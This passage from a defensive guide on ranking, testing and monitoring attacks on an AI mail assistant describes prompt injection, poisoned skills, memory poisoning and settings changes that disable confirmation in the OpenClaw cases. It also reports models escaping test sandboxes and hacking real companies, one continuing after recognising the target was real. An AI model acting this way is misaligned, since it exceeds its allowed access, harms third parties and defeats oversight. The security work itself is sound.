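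The team can use ATLAS to rank scenarios by matching each step to a technique, reading the cases that involved it and checking which of the linked mitigations the company lacks. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) turns that last check into a program. People first decide which mitigations are essential against each technique and which are optional. The program grades how feasible the technique is against a particular system, based on how weak those mitigations are, and grades impact separately. Unlike a count of past attacks, the result reflects the company's own defences, but an attack that nobody would bother to carry out can still get a high grade.

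### What the maturity labels measure

Since September 2025, ATLAS has also given techniques a maturity label, which records the strongest evidence that the technique works:

- *Feasible* means that researchers have shown it to work in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized* means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

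Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that shows techniques by label. If two scenarios would do similar harm and the team has time for only one, it makes sense to choose the one whose steps real attackers have already used.

The labels are easy to misread as probabilities. *Realized* means that the technique has worked against at least one victim, whose system may have been very different from the team's. The label also applies to a single technique, so an attack path might consist entirely of *Realized* techniques that nobody has combined, or that no attacker on the team's list could carry out.

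A low label is also weak evidence of safety. A technique may be labeled only *Feasible* because it is impractical, or because the systems it works on have just come into use.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, the agent system that *MATRA* used for its attack trees, shows how quickly that can change. OpenClaw can act across a user's computer and accounts without continuous human oversight. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of four OpenClaw cases that had come to light in the previous sixteen days.

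In the earliest case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet. The researcher could read passwords and keys for connected services from the agent's configuration file. The researcher also typed requests into the chat window to make the agent use its add-ons, known as skills, and gained full control of the container, the isolated environment where the agent ran.

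Another case involved a poisoned skill on a public registry where developers share skills. Hidden instructions in the skill could make the agent run an attacker's code on the user's computer. The researchers also showed that flaws in the registry's interface could make a skill look more trustworthy than it was. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

The attack in the February 1 case took one click on a malicious link. The linked page changed the agent's settings, which could turn off user confirmation requests and let commands run outside the sandbox. According to MITRE, the full attack took milliseconds, too fast for a person watching the screen to intervene.

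Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. When an AI agent read the page, it ran a script that added instructions to its future prompts. An attacker could then keep sending the agent new commands from a remote server.

MITRE drew all four cases as paths on one attack graph and looked for techniques that recurred. These were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on.

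This use of "choke point" is looser than a defender needs, because a technique can recur often and blocking it can still leave some paths open. In MITRE's summary of the one-click attack, for example, the malicious page changes the settings directly, and the model never has to follow a hidden instruction. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would apparently not have stopped that attack. To find choke points, a team has to trace each path and check whether the attacker could get around the shared step.

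MITRE also matched the techniques to countermeasures. These are the entries closest to the mail assistant, together with two that show a gap:

| Technique | What makes it possible in OpenClaw | Maturity | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | The agent follows instructions in search results, messages and skills | Demonstrated | Filters on what the model reads and writes; limits on tool use when the agent is handling untrusted text |
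| Software supply chain compromise | Skills run with all of the agent's privileges | Realized | Narrower permissions for tools |
| Memory poisoning | The memory stores web text and user commands alike, with no trust level or expiry date | Demonstrated | Protection of the memory; logging; separation of the agent's parts; narrower permissions |
| Sending data out with the agent's tools | Nobody has to approve the transfer | Realized | Human approval; filters; limits on tool use |
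| Changing the agent's configuration | Text that the agent reads can switch off its security features | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Escaping to the host computer | Commands can run outside the closed-off environment | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |

Changing the configuration is one of the recurring techniques, but MITRE had no countermeasure for it. A team that ranked its work only by how often a technique occurs would put this one near the top and then might have nothing to install. The team could still watch the configuration for changes or stop using the agent for sensitive work.

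MITRE says the investigation uncovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, but it doesn't mark which ones are new. Several techniques in its table, including memory poisoning and changing an agent's configuration, were already in the September 2025 release. The new ones are presumably among the rest, which include destroying data through the agent's tools.

The investigation was useful because it was fast, and it gives other teams a pattern to copy. MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood and the most frequent techniques as a guide to the most likely weaknesses. But the investigation provides little evidence of what attackers usually do, because it covered only four cases and security researchers were behind all of them.

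### Why simple attacks come first

Evidence about real attackers suggests cutting the list differently, by putting simple, low-effort attacks first. The study of fraudulent websites that Microsoft's red team cites is from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would shift a model's output, so a program can use it to adjust an input step by step until the model makes the wrong decision. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that abundant real-world evidence shows attackers using "simple tactics" instead.

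Computing gradients usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give outsiders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network break-ins, and repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. Such attacks may still have happened, since an investigator who finds a strange input may be unable to tell how the attacker made it.

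The original paper also dates from December 2022, before companies gave language models access to their mail and files. Bullwinkel and colleagues found much the same with newer systems. In their operations, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They add that jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its safety training) written by people circulate much more widely on online forums than those computed by a program.

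A count in *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, is consistent with this. Of about 9,900 AI incidents and hazards that the OECD recorded between August 2024 and August 2026, only about 240, roughly 2 percent, were attacks on an AI system. These attacks used familiar methods, such as abusing permissions, tampering with suppliers' software and demanding ransoms. The article's author sorted the incidents personally, and the database contains only events that the press reported, so it would probably not include a quiet theft of a price file.

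"Simple" is also becoming harder to define, because attackers can now get help from AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied people who had used Anthropic's models for cyberattacks. The analysis covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. With AI's help, people who aren't experts can now carry out steps that once required one, such as finding valid accounts inside a network.

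These people used AI to carry out attacks, mostly on targets other than AI systems, so the figures aren't direct evidence about prompt injection. They do suggest that a team should consider how much time, money and access an attack would take, and give less weight to how much expertise it seems to need. For the mail assistant, a hidden instruction that anyone could write in ten minutes should rank above an attack that requires a copy of the model. A long attack with many technical steps shouldn't rank lower just because it looks difficult.

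### Estimating each path

The next task is to put rough numbers on the remaining paths. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this by dividing an attack scenario into steps from MITRE's catalogue and estimating the chance that each step succeeds. It leaves steps such as reconnaissance undivided because they succeed almost every time.

The mail assistant's attack tree has three paths to the price calculation. The figures below are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying the figures along a path gives the chance that the whole attack works.

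| Step | Hostile mail | Tampered plug-in | Planted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text reaches the assistant | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| The assistant follows it (for the memory path, it saves the false entry) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The assistant later retrieves the entry and follows it | – | – | 0.4 |
| The assistant finds the price calculation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The file reaches the outsider | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
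| Whole path | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The hostile mail succeeds 3 times in 100. The plug-in path is the least likely of the three for this company. It fails mostly at the start, because an outsider would rarely manage to alter the plug-in and get the company to install it. Once the altered plug-in is installed, the assistant is more likely to follow the text, since it comes from a tool the company chose. Maturity labels alone might have put this path first, because MITRE's table lists tampering with AI software as *Realized* and prompt injection and memory poisoning as *Demonstrated*.

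It is easy to forget that the 0.6 is conditional on the earlier steps. It is the chance that the assistant finds the price calculation when it is already following the outsider's instructions. A tester who measured how often the assistant finds files for ordinary employees could get a quite different result, because an employee knows what the file is called and the fraudster may not.

Splitting a path into more steps can also make it look less likely than it is, because every additional guess below 1 lowers the product. The memory path has an extra factor because saving a note and using it later are separate events, and either can fail. But if an author split "the assistant finds the price calculation" into opening the search, typing the query and reading the results, and guessed 0.8 for each, the estimate would fall with no new evidence to justify it.

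If an attacker tries each path once, the expected number of successes is 0.03 + 0.003 + 0.006 = 0.039. The company can compare two fixes. A filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail halves the second factor of the mail and memory paths. Requiring an employee's approval before the assistant sends anything to an outside recipient cuts the last factor of every path from 0.5 to 0.05.

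| | Hostile mail | Tampered plug-in | Planted memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| Filter | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| Approval | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0039 |

The filter removes a little under half of the expected successes and approval removes 90 percent. Approval does better partly because it is the stronger measure in this example, but also because of where it acts. The three paths share their last two factors, so the total can be written as

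(0.1 + 0.01 + 0.02) × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.039

where the numbers in brackets are the chances of getting the assistant to follow the attacker by each path. Sending the file out is a choke point, and dividing its factor by ten divides the whole total by ten. The filter only affects two of the three numbers in the brackets. To match approval, it would have to stop about 97.5 percent of the hidden instructions that now succeed.

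All three paths lead to the same loss, so the company can rank them by probability alone. Scenarios with different harms also need cost estimates, because a scenario that is a tenth as likely as another but costs twenty times as much should rank above it. If losing the bid costs $1 million, one attempt on each path has an expected cost of $39,000, which approval reduces to $3,900. A fraudster who can send mail for free will probably make more than the single attempts these figures assume.

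### When the numbers are guesses

These numbers are guesses. Nobody at the company knows whether the chance of a tampered plug-in is 0.02 or 0.2, and writing a guess as a decimal doesn't make it more accurate. The team therefore couldn't justify treating 0.039 as a forecast.

But the team only needs to choose between fixes, and it can check whether a wrong guess would change the choice. Suppose the plug-in's first factor is ten times larger than the team guessed. The plug-in path then has a 0.03 chance of success, the same as the hostile mail, and the total without any fix rises to 0.066. The mail filter would lower that total to 0.048, and approval would lower it to 0.0066. Approval still ranks first, by a wider margin than before, because a mail filter does nothing about plug-ins.

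The guess about how well approval works matters more. Busy employees might click "yes" without reading, for example. If approval cut the last factor only to about 0.27, it would leave 0.021, no better than the filter. So the team should spend its time finding out how carefully people check these requests, and can leave the plug-in estimate rough. The design of the approval step will greatly affect the last factor.

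The comparison also assumes that the tree includes every way out. Adjusting the numbers won't reveal a missing exit, such as a shared web link, so someone should look for missing exits before the company pays for a fix at a supposed choke point.

### Keeping room for attacks without precedent

Published cases also reflect what researchers choose to look for. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on AI, most of them from ATLAS. Some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked realistic or even live systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them. Teams that rank scenarios by the number of published cases may therefore spend time on attacks that mainly interest researchers.

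They may also miss attacks that nobody has studied. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios, and for gaps in its coverage of systems that coordinate several agents. MITRE has since added many techniques for agents. The reliance on documented attacks is harder to change because it makes the catalogue trustworthy and keeps it selective enough to help shorten a list of scenarios.

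The team using the catalogue has to correct for this. It can reserve some of its tests, say two out of ten, for scenarios chosen by severity alone. These scenarios still have to pass the check against the attacker's abilities, but they don't need to be likely or have a published case.

For example, a fraudster might use hidden instructions to make the assistant change one figure in a draft bid. No file leaves the company, so requiring approval for emails to strangers would not help, and the company might win the contract at a price that loses money for years. The team may find no published case like this and have no basis for estimating how often anyone would try it. One of the two reserved tests could at least show whether the assistant can edit the draft without anyone noticing.

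## Testing a scenario by discussion and by attack

The company with the mail assistant can test each of its ten scenarios with a tabletop exercise or by adversary emulation. A tabletop exercise is a discussion that takes an afternoon and can't damage anything, but it can't show whether the assistant would really send the file. Emulation, in which testers carry out the attacker's steps, can show that, but it costs more and can go badly wrong, as several AI companies learned in 2026.

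### When a discussion is enough

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an incident and the people who would handle it explain what they would do. For the mail assistant, the exercise might begin with a salesperson finding a message she didn't write in her sent folder, with the price calculation attached. The bid is due in nine days. The participants then have to work out who can switch off the assistant for all 400 employees, whether anyone can tell which other files have left the company, and whether the company should change its price.

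These questions are about people, authority and plans, so a discussion can answer them. The group might discover that only the supplier can switch off the assistant and that nobody has the supplier's emergency number, a gap the company can fix the same day.

A discussion is much weaker on questions about the system itself. If an engineer says that the mail filter would stop the fraudster's message, the others will probably believe it and move on. When the outcome of a scenario depends on a claim like this, somebody has to carry out at least that step. Claims about records need checking too. Staff may all agree that the company keeps the assistant's search history for a month when the company deletes it after a week.

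IBM's *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* recommends combining the two methods by simulating an attack on the organisation, then basing the discussion on what the attackers found. IBM sells this combination, but the reasoning is sound. Participants can't dismiss an attack as unworkable if testers have already carried it out. The discussion can then cover steps that no one would want to carry out in a test, such as telling a customer that its confidential documents have leaked.

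Tabletops also fail when nobody knows what they are for. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley quotes a security researcher who says that people without a clear plan end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, asks clients why they want one and looks for measurable objectives. The mail assistant's company might decide that staff should need at most 15 minutes to name the person who can switch off the assistant, and at most an hour to list every file it sent that morning. The facilitator can make this harder by announcing that a tool has failed or, in one consultant's example, that the chief information officer is stuck in an elevator.

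### Exercises by governments and AI companies

In June 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, led the first federal tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia, responding to an imaginary attack on a system that used AI. They came from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. CyberScoop (2024) reported that cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

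A second exercise followed, with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their operations. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises. Participants examined how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, what information they could share with each other and the government, and where their plans needed work. The second group also tried out a draft playbook for sharing information.

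CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. According to CISA, about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises that shaped it. The playbook tells companies how to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily, and what CISA may do with the reports. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) adds that the playbook's categories of information are also meant for infrastructure operators outside the partnership. The tabletop exercises were not meant to test whether a particular attack would work, but they were a sensible way to develop the playbook because the uncertainty was about who would tell whom.

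In later government exercises, AI has more often been the attacker's or defender's tool than the target. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon to discuss an enemy that uses AI to attack Army networks faster than people can respond. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* says the aim was to find existing AI tools that could help the defenders. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes an exercise closer to the mail assistant's problem, in which members of two congressional committees worked through a crisis over Taiwan. In the scenario, suspected Chinese attackers disrupted ports, railways and airports, using methods that included prompt injection against AI systems.

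In NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, some 1,800 people spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries on a cyber range, a network built for practising attacks and defence, while a red team tried to steal data and shut down power grids. An Irish participant says in The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) that one of Ireland's two teams lost control of its virtual power grid for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering it. A tabletop exercise can't measure that kind of recovery time. The exercise did not cover attacks on AI, and a lead planner confirmed that it does not yet use AI, according to Head Topics' *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (2026).

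AI companies hold their own discussions. In Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for them, without treating any as inevitable. Exame's *E se a IA sair do controle?* (2026) notes that having written procedures doesn't prove they will work in an emergency.

### Carrying out the attacker's steps

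To emulate the fraudster, testers need a written attack path, a system to attack and rules about what they may do. MITRE has started preparing reusable attack paths and systems to attack. Cunningham and Dotter report that its initial scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The code for these scenarios uses Ansible, software that sets up computers from written instructions, and lets testers choose which model to attack. In May 2026 MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its platform for automating emulation.

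This would help a company that changes its assistant's model every few months, because testers could rebuild the same test around the new model. They would still have to add whatever is specific to the company, such as the plug-in for booking meeting rooms or the shared folder where sales staff leave price calculations.

Google's rules of engagement limit an emulation without making it useless. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's AI red team may attack only systems, services and devices that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. The team never has access to real customer data during its exercises, and if testers find a flaw that might expose such data, they take steps to avoid accessing it. To keep the attack realistic, they create and attack synthetic accounts, which belong to no real person.

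The mail assistant's testers could copy this arrangement. They might create 60 synthetic employees with invented mail and files, put a fake price calculation in the usual folder, and use an outside address they control as the fraudster's. The attack succeeds if the fake file arrives at that address.

Rules like these put some steps off limits. The company doesn't own the plug-in maker's computers, so its testers can't try to alter the plug-in there. But they can install an altered copy in the test system and start from there. They would learn how often the assistant follows text from a tampered plug-in, but not how easily an outsider could tamper with one, which was the most uncertain figure in the company's estimate for that path.

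Google also requires a detailed log of everything its red team does. The log protects live systems and the testers, since anyone can later check what the testers did. It also helps the blue team tell the exercise apart from a real attack. For example, if a suspicious email arrives at 2:30 p.m. and the log has no entry for it, the blue team should treat it as hostile. After the exercise, the two teams compare the log with what the defenders noticed and missed.

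For the mail assistant, the log should record how far each attempt got as well as whether it succeeded. Suppose 60 attempts all fail. The model is resisting the attack if the assistant ignored the hidden instructions every time. But if the assistant searched for the price calculation 12 times and didn't find it because the folder had an odd name, those 12 attempts failed by luck.

### What automation speeds up

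Testers can run attacks in bulk with free tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak, but they have to configure the attacks and interpret the output themselves. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over much of this work. The tester states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs the attacks, scores the responses and writes a report.

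Dheekonda and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the agent, and they claim that it reduces weeks of work to hours. In their case study, the agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout model and had a success rate of about 85 percent without any human-written code. The time saving is plausible because so much of the work is repetitive. The 85 percent figure is less informative for someone defending a product because it measures how often a model produced harmful text. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company builds the model into a product and lets it act.

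People still decide what to attack, why and how aggressively, and they review the results. For the mail assistant, an automated attacker could try hundreds of versions of the same hostile mail overnight, far more than a person could write. But if its goal is to make the assistant send the price calculation, it does not need to report that the assistant can change a figure in the draft bid without anyone noticing. A tester reading the records might notice that the assistant opened the draft with permission to edit it, and write a new scenario.

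Google is also putting a lot of effort into automated red teaming, partly because real attackers use AI. Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that such attackers move so quickly that sensitive information may be gone before an alert reaches the defenders. An exercise run at human speed could therefore make the blue team look better prepared than it is.

### Reading results that vary from run to run

Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacking a language model to social engineering (manipulating people) because the attacker persuades the system and can't count on the same result each time. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe, and even many failed attacks can be misleading.

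The company estimated that the hostile mail had a 3 percent chance of success per attempt. If that is correct and the testers make 60 independent attempts, there is about a 16 percent chance (0.97^60) that every attempt fails and the testers see no leak, even though the weakness exists.

After 60 failed attempts, the testers can still estimate how high the true success rate might be. They look for the rate *p* at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05 gives about 4.9 percent, which statisticians call the 95 percent upper limit. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which here gives 5 percent.

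| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper limit on the true rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 54% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 16% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

A red team could therefore attack an assistant 20 times and see no leaks, even if the assistant leaks in one of every eight attacks on average.

The true success rate is also uncertain when some attempts succeed. If the file leaks in 10 of 50 attempts, the observed rate is 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 34 percent. Testers should report the number of attempts and successes alongside the percentage so that readers can calculate the interval.

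The fraudster doesn't need a high success rate because mail costs almost nothing to send. If each mail has a 3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent mails is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. If the true rate is 4.9 percent, the upper limit after 60 attempts without a success, the chance is over 99 percent. A reported success rate "below 5 percent" therefore doesn't mean that the company is safe.

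These figures depend on the attempts being independent, which real ones may not be. If the mail filter learns to recognise the fraudster's wording after the first message, the other 99 may all fail. Differences between employees matter too. Suppose a tenth of employees use a setting that makes their assistants leak the file 30 percent of the time, and the other employees' assistants never leak it. The average is still 3 percent. A fraudster who sends one mail to each of 100 randomly chosen employees still has about a 95 percent chance of getting the file. One who sends all 100 mails to a single randomly chosen employee has about a 10 percent chance, because nine in ten employees have assistants that never leak it. Testers should therefore spread their attempts across different accounts and settings and report the results for each group.

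Testers can also learn more from the same number of attempts by starting partway along the path. The company estimates that the fraudster's text reaches the assistant only half the time. If testers place the text directly in front of the assistant, the chance that the rest of the attack works is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6 percent, and the chance that all 60 attempts fail falls from 16 percent to about 2 percent. They must then halve the measured rate to estimate the chance for the whole path, and separately check how often such mail gets through.

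The testers don't need this arithmetic to show that an attack is possible. If the fake price calculation arrives at their address even once, the path works and the company has something to fix.

### When two success rates can be compared

Companies often want to use success rates to choose between two assistants or to show that a new version is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many such comparisons are unsound and sets out two conditions that together would justify a comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

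Published research has broken the first condition. In one study, a new jailbreak method appeared to succeed 89 percent of the time, against 31 percent for an older method. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method and judged the most promising one, but had judged a single response with the older method. A request that works 1 percent of the time would produce at least one success in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time, so much of the apparent advantage could come from the extra tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

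Its own experiments suggest that repetition alone is surprisingly effective. The researchers gave an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, without disguising them and with the model set to vary its answers widely. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, and less than 60 percent for most of the others. The two studies judged answers differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a team that claims to have found a new attack should at least show that it works better than repeating the original request.

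A rate based on many tries may be the more useful number for the mail assistant, since the fraudster can send 100 mails. But it's a mistake to compare one supplier's rate per mail with another supplier's rate per hundred mails.

The second condition is that the test measures what it is meant to measure. The same 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, and ten of them were about political activities. The researchers read those ten and found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. A model that answered all ten would have looked dangerous largely because of the choice of questions.

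Errors in judging the answers can distort a comparison as well. Testers often use another language model as the judge. The rate it reports will on average be

(share of real successes it recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes × (1 − true rate)).

In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80 percent of each system's responses. Yet the reported success rates are 60 percent for one system and 46 percent for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

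False alarms distort the reported success rate even more when real successes are rare. Suppose the mail assistant leaks 3 percent of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90 percent of the leaks but also flags 5 percent of the failed attacks. The reported rate will be about (0.9 × 0.03) + (0.05 × 0.97) = 7.6 percent, and almost two-thirds of the reported leaks will be false. The company can avoid this problem by checking whether the fake file arrived instead of using a judge.

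*Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends that testers define exactly what they are measuring and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. For the mail assistant, the definition might be "the chance that one mail from an outsider without a password makes the assistant send them the price calculation, averaged over accounts set up like those of real employees". Two suppliers could both run that test. The researchers accept that none of this applies to red teaming that only aims to find new failures, as much of it does.

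### When the test itself does harm

Everything so far assumes that the attack stays inside the test system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed that their own models entered real organisations' systems during security tests.

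Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this can happen. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve information the tester has hidden there. Anthropic's instructions stated that the models had no internet access. In fact they had access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

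In four of the runs, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems then ran. Anthropic says the models at first mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models involved continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

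Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had carried that risk, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96 percent chance of showing nothing wrong. The risk was not spread evenly, since four of the six runs used the same scenario, but a few safe rehearsals still can't establish that a test is contained. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress, objects that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

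Meta's statement was much shorter. According to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Huo called the statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026). According to a report quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Google confirmed that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies in May 2026, also in a test run by Irregular.

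Anthropic says that both it and the testing company could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the tests more closely, and that it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argues that the government should set standards for testing, containment and disclosure before something worse happens.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both. It cited poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning about whether their targets were real, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since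 added a deliberately misconfigured test to see what a model does when no permitted solution exists.

Anthropic paused its security tests and then changed how it runs them. It now asks outside testers to follow these practices when they work with models whose safeguards against hacking it has reduced:

- Run the test in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
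- Look for gaps in the isolation before starting, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another one.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
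- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and stop the run if it goes outside the limits.

For evaluations that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its limits. This is difficult. In a separate incident, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

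The mail assistant's company faces a smaller version of the same problem, because its test has to let mail out. The testers should set the mail server to deliver only to the address they control, and before each session they should send a message to another address to confirm that the server blocks it. They should invent company names that no real business uses and check that the fake price calculation is where the assistant can find it. If an AI agent is writing the hostile mails, its instructions should state the limits of the exercise. The assistant under attack should receive only its normal instructions, since telling it about the test could change the behaviour the testers are trying to measure.

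## Turning a scenario into monitoring

A rehearsal of the fraudster's attack leaves records behind, and the blue team can use them to work out how it would notice a real one. Suppose the testers have got the assistant to mail the fake price calculation to their own address. The red and blue teams then go through the attack path together and ask the same questions about each step:

1. What trace does this step leave?
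2. Does the company record that trace?
3. What rule would pick it out from ordinary activity?
4. Who gets the alert, and what do they do?

For the hostile mail, the answers might look like this:

| Step | Trace | Recorded? | Detection rule | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster sends the mail | A message containing text that a human reader can't see | Yes, on the mail server | Hidden text, or wording from known attacks | Nobody yet; the system marks the message |
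| The assistant reads it while summarising the morning's mail | A call that opens the message, and the fact that its text came from outside | The call, but not the source of the text | None; the system marks the session as containing outside text | Nobody yet |
| The assistant searches for the price calculation | The search terms, the files found and the employee's request | Only the search terms, for a week | A file search when the employee asked only for a summary | An analyst reads the session the same day and asks the employee about it |
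| The assistant mails the file out | The recipient and the attachment | Yes | Outside text in the session, then mail to an address the company has never written to | The analyst on call suspends the assistant for that account, saves the records and lists every file it sent |
| The fraudster sells the prices | Nothing the company can see | No | None | A sales manager who notices a suspiciously well-judged rival bid tells the blue team |

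The first two steps don't warrant their own alerts, because the company receives 8,000 outside emails a day and some contain hidden text for harmless reasons, such as newsletter preview lines. Marking these steps is still useful because the rule for outgoing email depends on the marks.

The third row depends on whether the employee asked for a file search, which nobody can check if the company doesn't keep the employee's request. In that case, the blue team has to start recording requests before it can write the rule.

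Teams can easily leave the last column vague. An analyst who sees "unusual search" overnight and has no authority to suspend the assistant can only write it down. In a 2022 article for the security training company SANS, Orchilles recommends delivering each alert with its context, the reasoning behind it and possible responses. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* describes a guide that Microsoft published in June 2026 to help investigators reconstruct what happened inside its AI services.

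*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for 14 categories of threat, matching each route of attack to the records and checks that could reveal it. In one example, an agent searches a mailbox and gets back a message telling it to delete a project folder. The paper suggests checking whether text that should be data reads like an instruction. That check could work well for a weather service but would work badly for a mailbox, because colleagues and customers routinely write instructions to each other.

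### What the assistant has to record

Microsoft gives an example of an attack that ordinary monitoring would miss. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web, the research agent returns a page with hidden instructions, and the email agent forwards confidential documents to outsiders. No program crashes and no error appears, so measures such as uptime and response time look normal.

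To reconstruct an attack like this, the mail assistant's log needs to include:

- the source of each piece of text the assistant read, so that an analyst can tell the employee's request from a stranger's mail;
- every tool call with its arguments, such as the search terms and the names of the files found;
- every change to the assistant's memory;
- the recipients and attachments of every mail;
- every approval request, what the employee saw and how quickly they answered;
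- an identifier that ties together the records of one session.

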